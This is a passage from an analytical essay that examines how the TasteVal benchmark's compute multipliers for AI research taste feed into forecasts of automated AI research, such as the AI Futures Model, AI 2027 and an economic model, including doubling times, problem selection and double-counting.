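This calculation may be too pessimistic. TasteVal counts time on a single chip, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time. That fits the AI Futures Model, where doubling taste doubles the speed of research. In the economic model, Jaffe and Sherburn treat the same multiplier as a doubling of one input, which speeds up research by less. If taste multiplied all research effort there too, it would contribute the full 0.151 regardless of how much the company spent on experiments, and AI researchers would have to add only another 0.003. Spending a third of the money on people would then hardly matter, provided that AI still directed all the experiments. The result therefore depends as much on where taste enters the equation, which is disputed, as on the measurement.

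### Will the trend continue?

The recent trend held up when Jaffe and Sherburn varied their method. However, its three doublings cover only about 14 ECI points, and both forecasting models apply the rate well beyond that range.

Other results from TasteVal give reasons to expect a slowdown. Final scores haven't accelerated, no submission contained an invented method, and errors in predicting experimental results have fallen slowly.

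Training could have the opposite effect. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training models specifically for experimental taste, in which case the trend is a by-product of general progress. The studies by Wen, Lin and their colleagues show that training can improve parts of taste, but a single large improvement wouldn't keep the multiplier doubling.

### Will problem selection keep up?

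The AI Futures Model combines problem selection and experimental taste in one number, so using TasteVal's rate in it assumes that problem selection improves as fast as experimental taste. The other studies give little support for this assumption. Opus 4.8 came close to TasteVal's experts but scored near chance on TASTE. TASTE measures agreement with experts, so it can't establish how slowly problem selection is improving, but its results show nothing like a doubling every 4.6 points.

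How much a delay would matter depends on how the two skills combine. If people choose the problems and AI makes the experiments on them twice as efficient, research still goes twice as fast, at least until people can't choose problems quickly enough. But if each skill accounts for half of overall taste on a logarithmic scale and problem selection doesn't improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 ECI points. That is slower than Kokotajlo's guess, and the interpolated share of simulations with a taste-only singularity would fall to about 40%.

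### From one chip to a data centre

Both substitutions assume that each ECI point adds as much to taste in frontier research as it does in TasteVal. The multipliers themselves can differ between the two settings, because halving every model's multiplier on large experiments would not change the growth rate.

The version of TasteVal with hidden scoring lowered the multipliers of Opus 5 and the much weaker Opus 4.5 by similar proportions, so Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that the doubling time changes when researchers have to invent their own measure of progress. But this result comes from only two models on four tasks. Shortening the compute budget did lengthen the doubling time, so the rate depends at least partly on the test's design.

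The work by Wang and colleagues is a more serious problem for this assumption, because it found that records of similar runs improved predictions more than a stronger model did. Laboratories have many records of small runs but few of the largest, which cost too much to repeat. If taste at the largest scale depends mainly on those scarce records, an extra ECI point could add less there than it does on a single chip. The studies in which the best optimizer or number of repetitions changed with model size also suggest that intuitions from small runs can fail, though none measured whether better models adapt.

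The estimate could instead be too low if models' advantage is growing faster in parallel experiments than on a single chip, as Jaffe and Sherburn suspect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report in which Phil Trammell, another of the nine economists, warns that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI automates research. If those limits are severe, saving time in a sequence of experiments matters more than TasteVal's small tasks suggest.

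### Is anything counted twice?

Every contestant in TasteVal uses the same Coder, so TasteVal's multiplier mostly leaves out the benefit of avoiding programs that would crash. Kokotajlo and Lifland already credit that benefit to coding, so including it in the multiplier would count it twice.

The economic model is more vulnerable, because γ already represents the benefit of better AI researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that this benefit doesn't include better experimental taste. Their results suggest some overlap, since Opus 5's compute multiplier was more than twice as high at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort. A company can therefore get some of the improvement either by using a better model or by having the old one think more, and γ is supposed to measure that tradeoff. If γ included all the improvement in taste, the extra term would disappear. A company that spent half its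 money on AI researchers would then need a γ of 0.31, slightly above the economists' range.

### Why 2.3, 3.25 and 1,000 measure different things

Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 and AI 2027's multipliers of 3.25 and 1,000 all have different baselines, so comparing them directly doesn't show how close AI is to either of AI 2027's figures.

| Figure | Comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Opus 5.5 with the best expert on each TasteVal task | Measured compute on small, fixed problems |
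| 3.25 | The best researcher at an AI company with the median one | Opinions of eight people |
| 1,000 | AI at the limits of intelligence with the best humans | Speculation about how far taste can improve |

Comparing the first two requires knowing how good TasteVal's experts are. If the best of them match a median researcher at a frontier company, Opus 5.5 is still behind that company's best researcher, who has 3.25 times the median researcher's taste. If they match the company's best researcher, Opus 5.5 has about 7.5 times the median researcher's taste on this kind of problem, which is already above the level the AI Futures Model requires for a superhuman AI researcher. The experts' past employers include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is consistent with both possibilities.

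A multiplier measured far below the ceiling of 1,000 can't show whether that ceiling exists. If TasteVal's best experts count as top humans, the multiplier would have to double almost nine more times to get from 2.3 to 1,000. That would take about 40 more ECI points at the recent rate, or nearly 140 at the rate before December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best achievable scores lie far beyond the experts' scores, which means testing future models could show whether the gains level off before 1,000.
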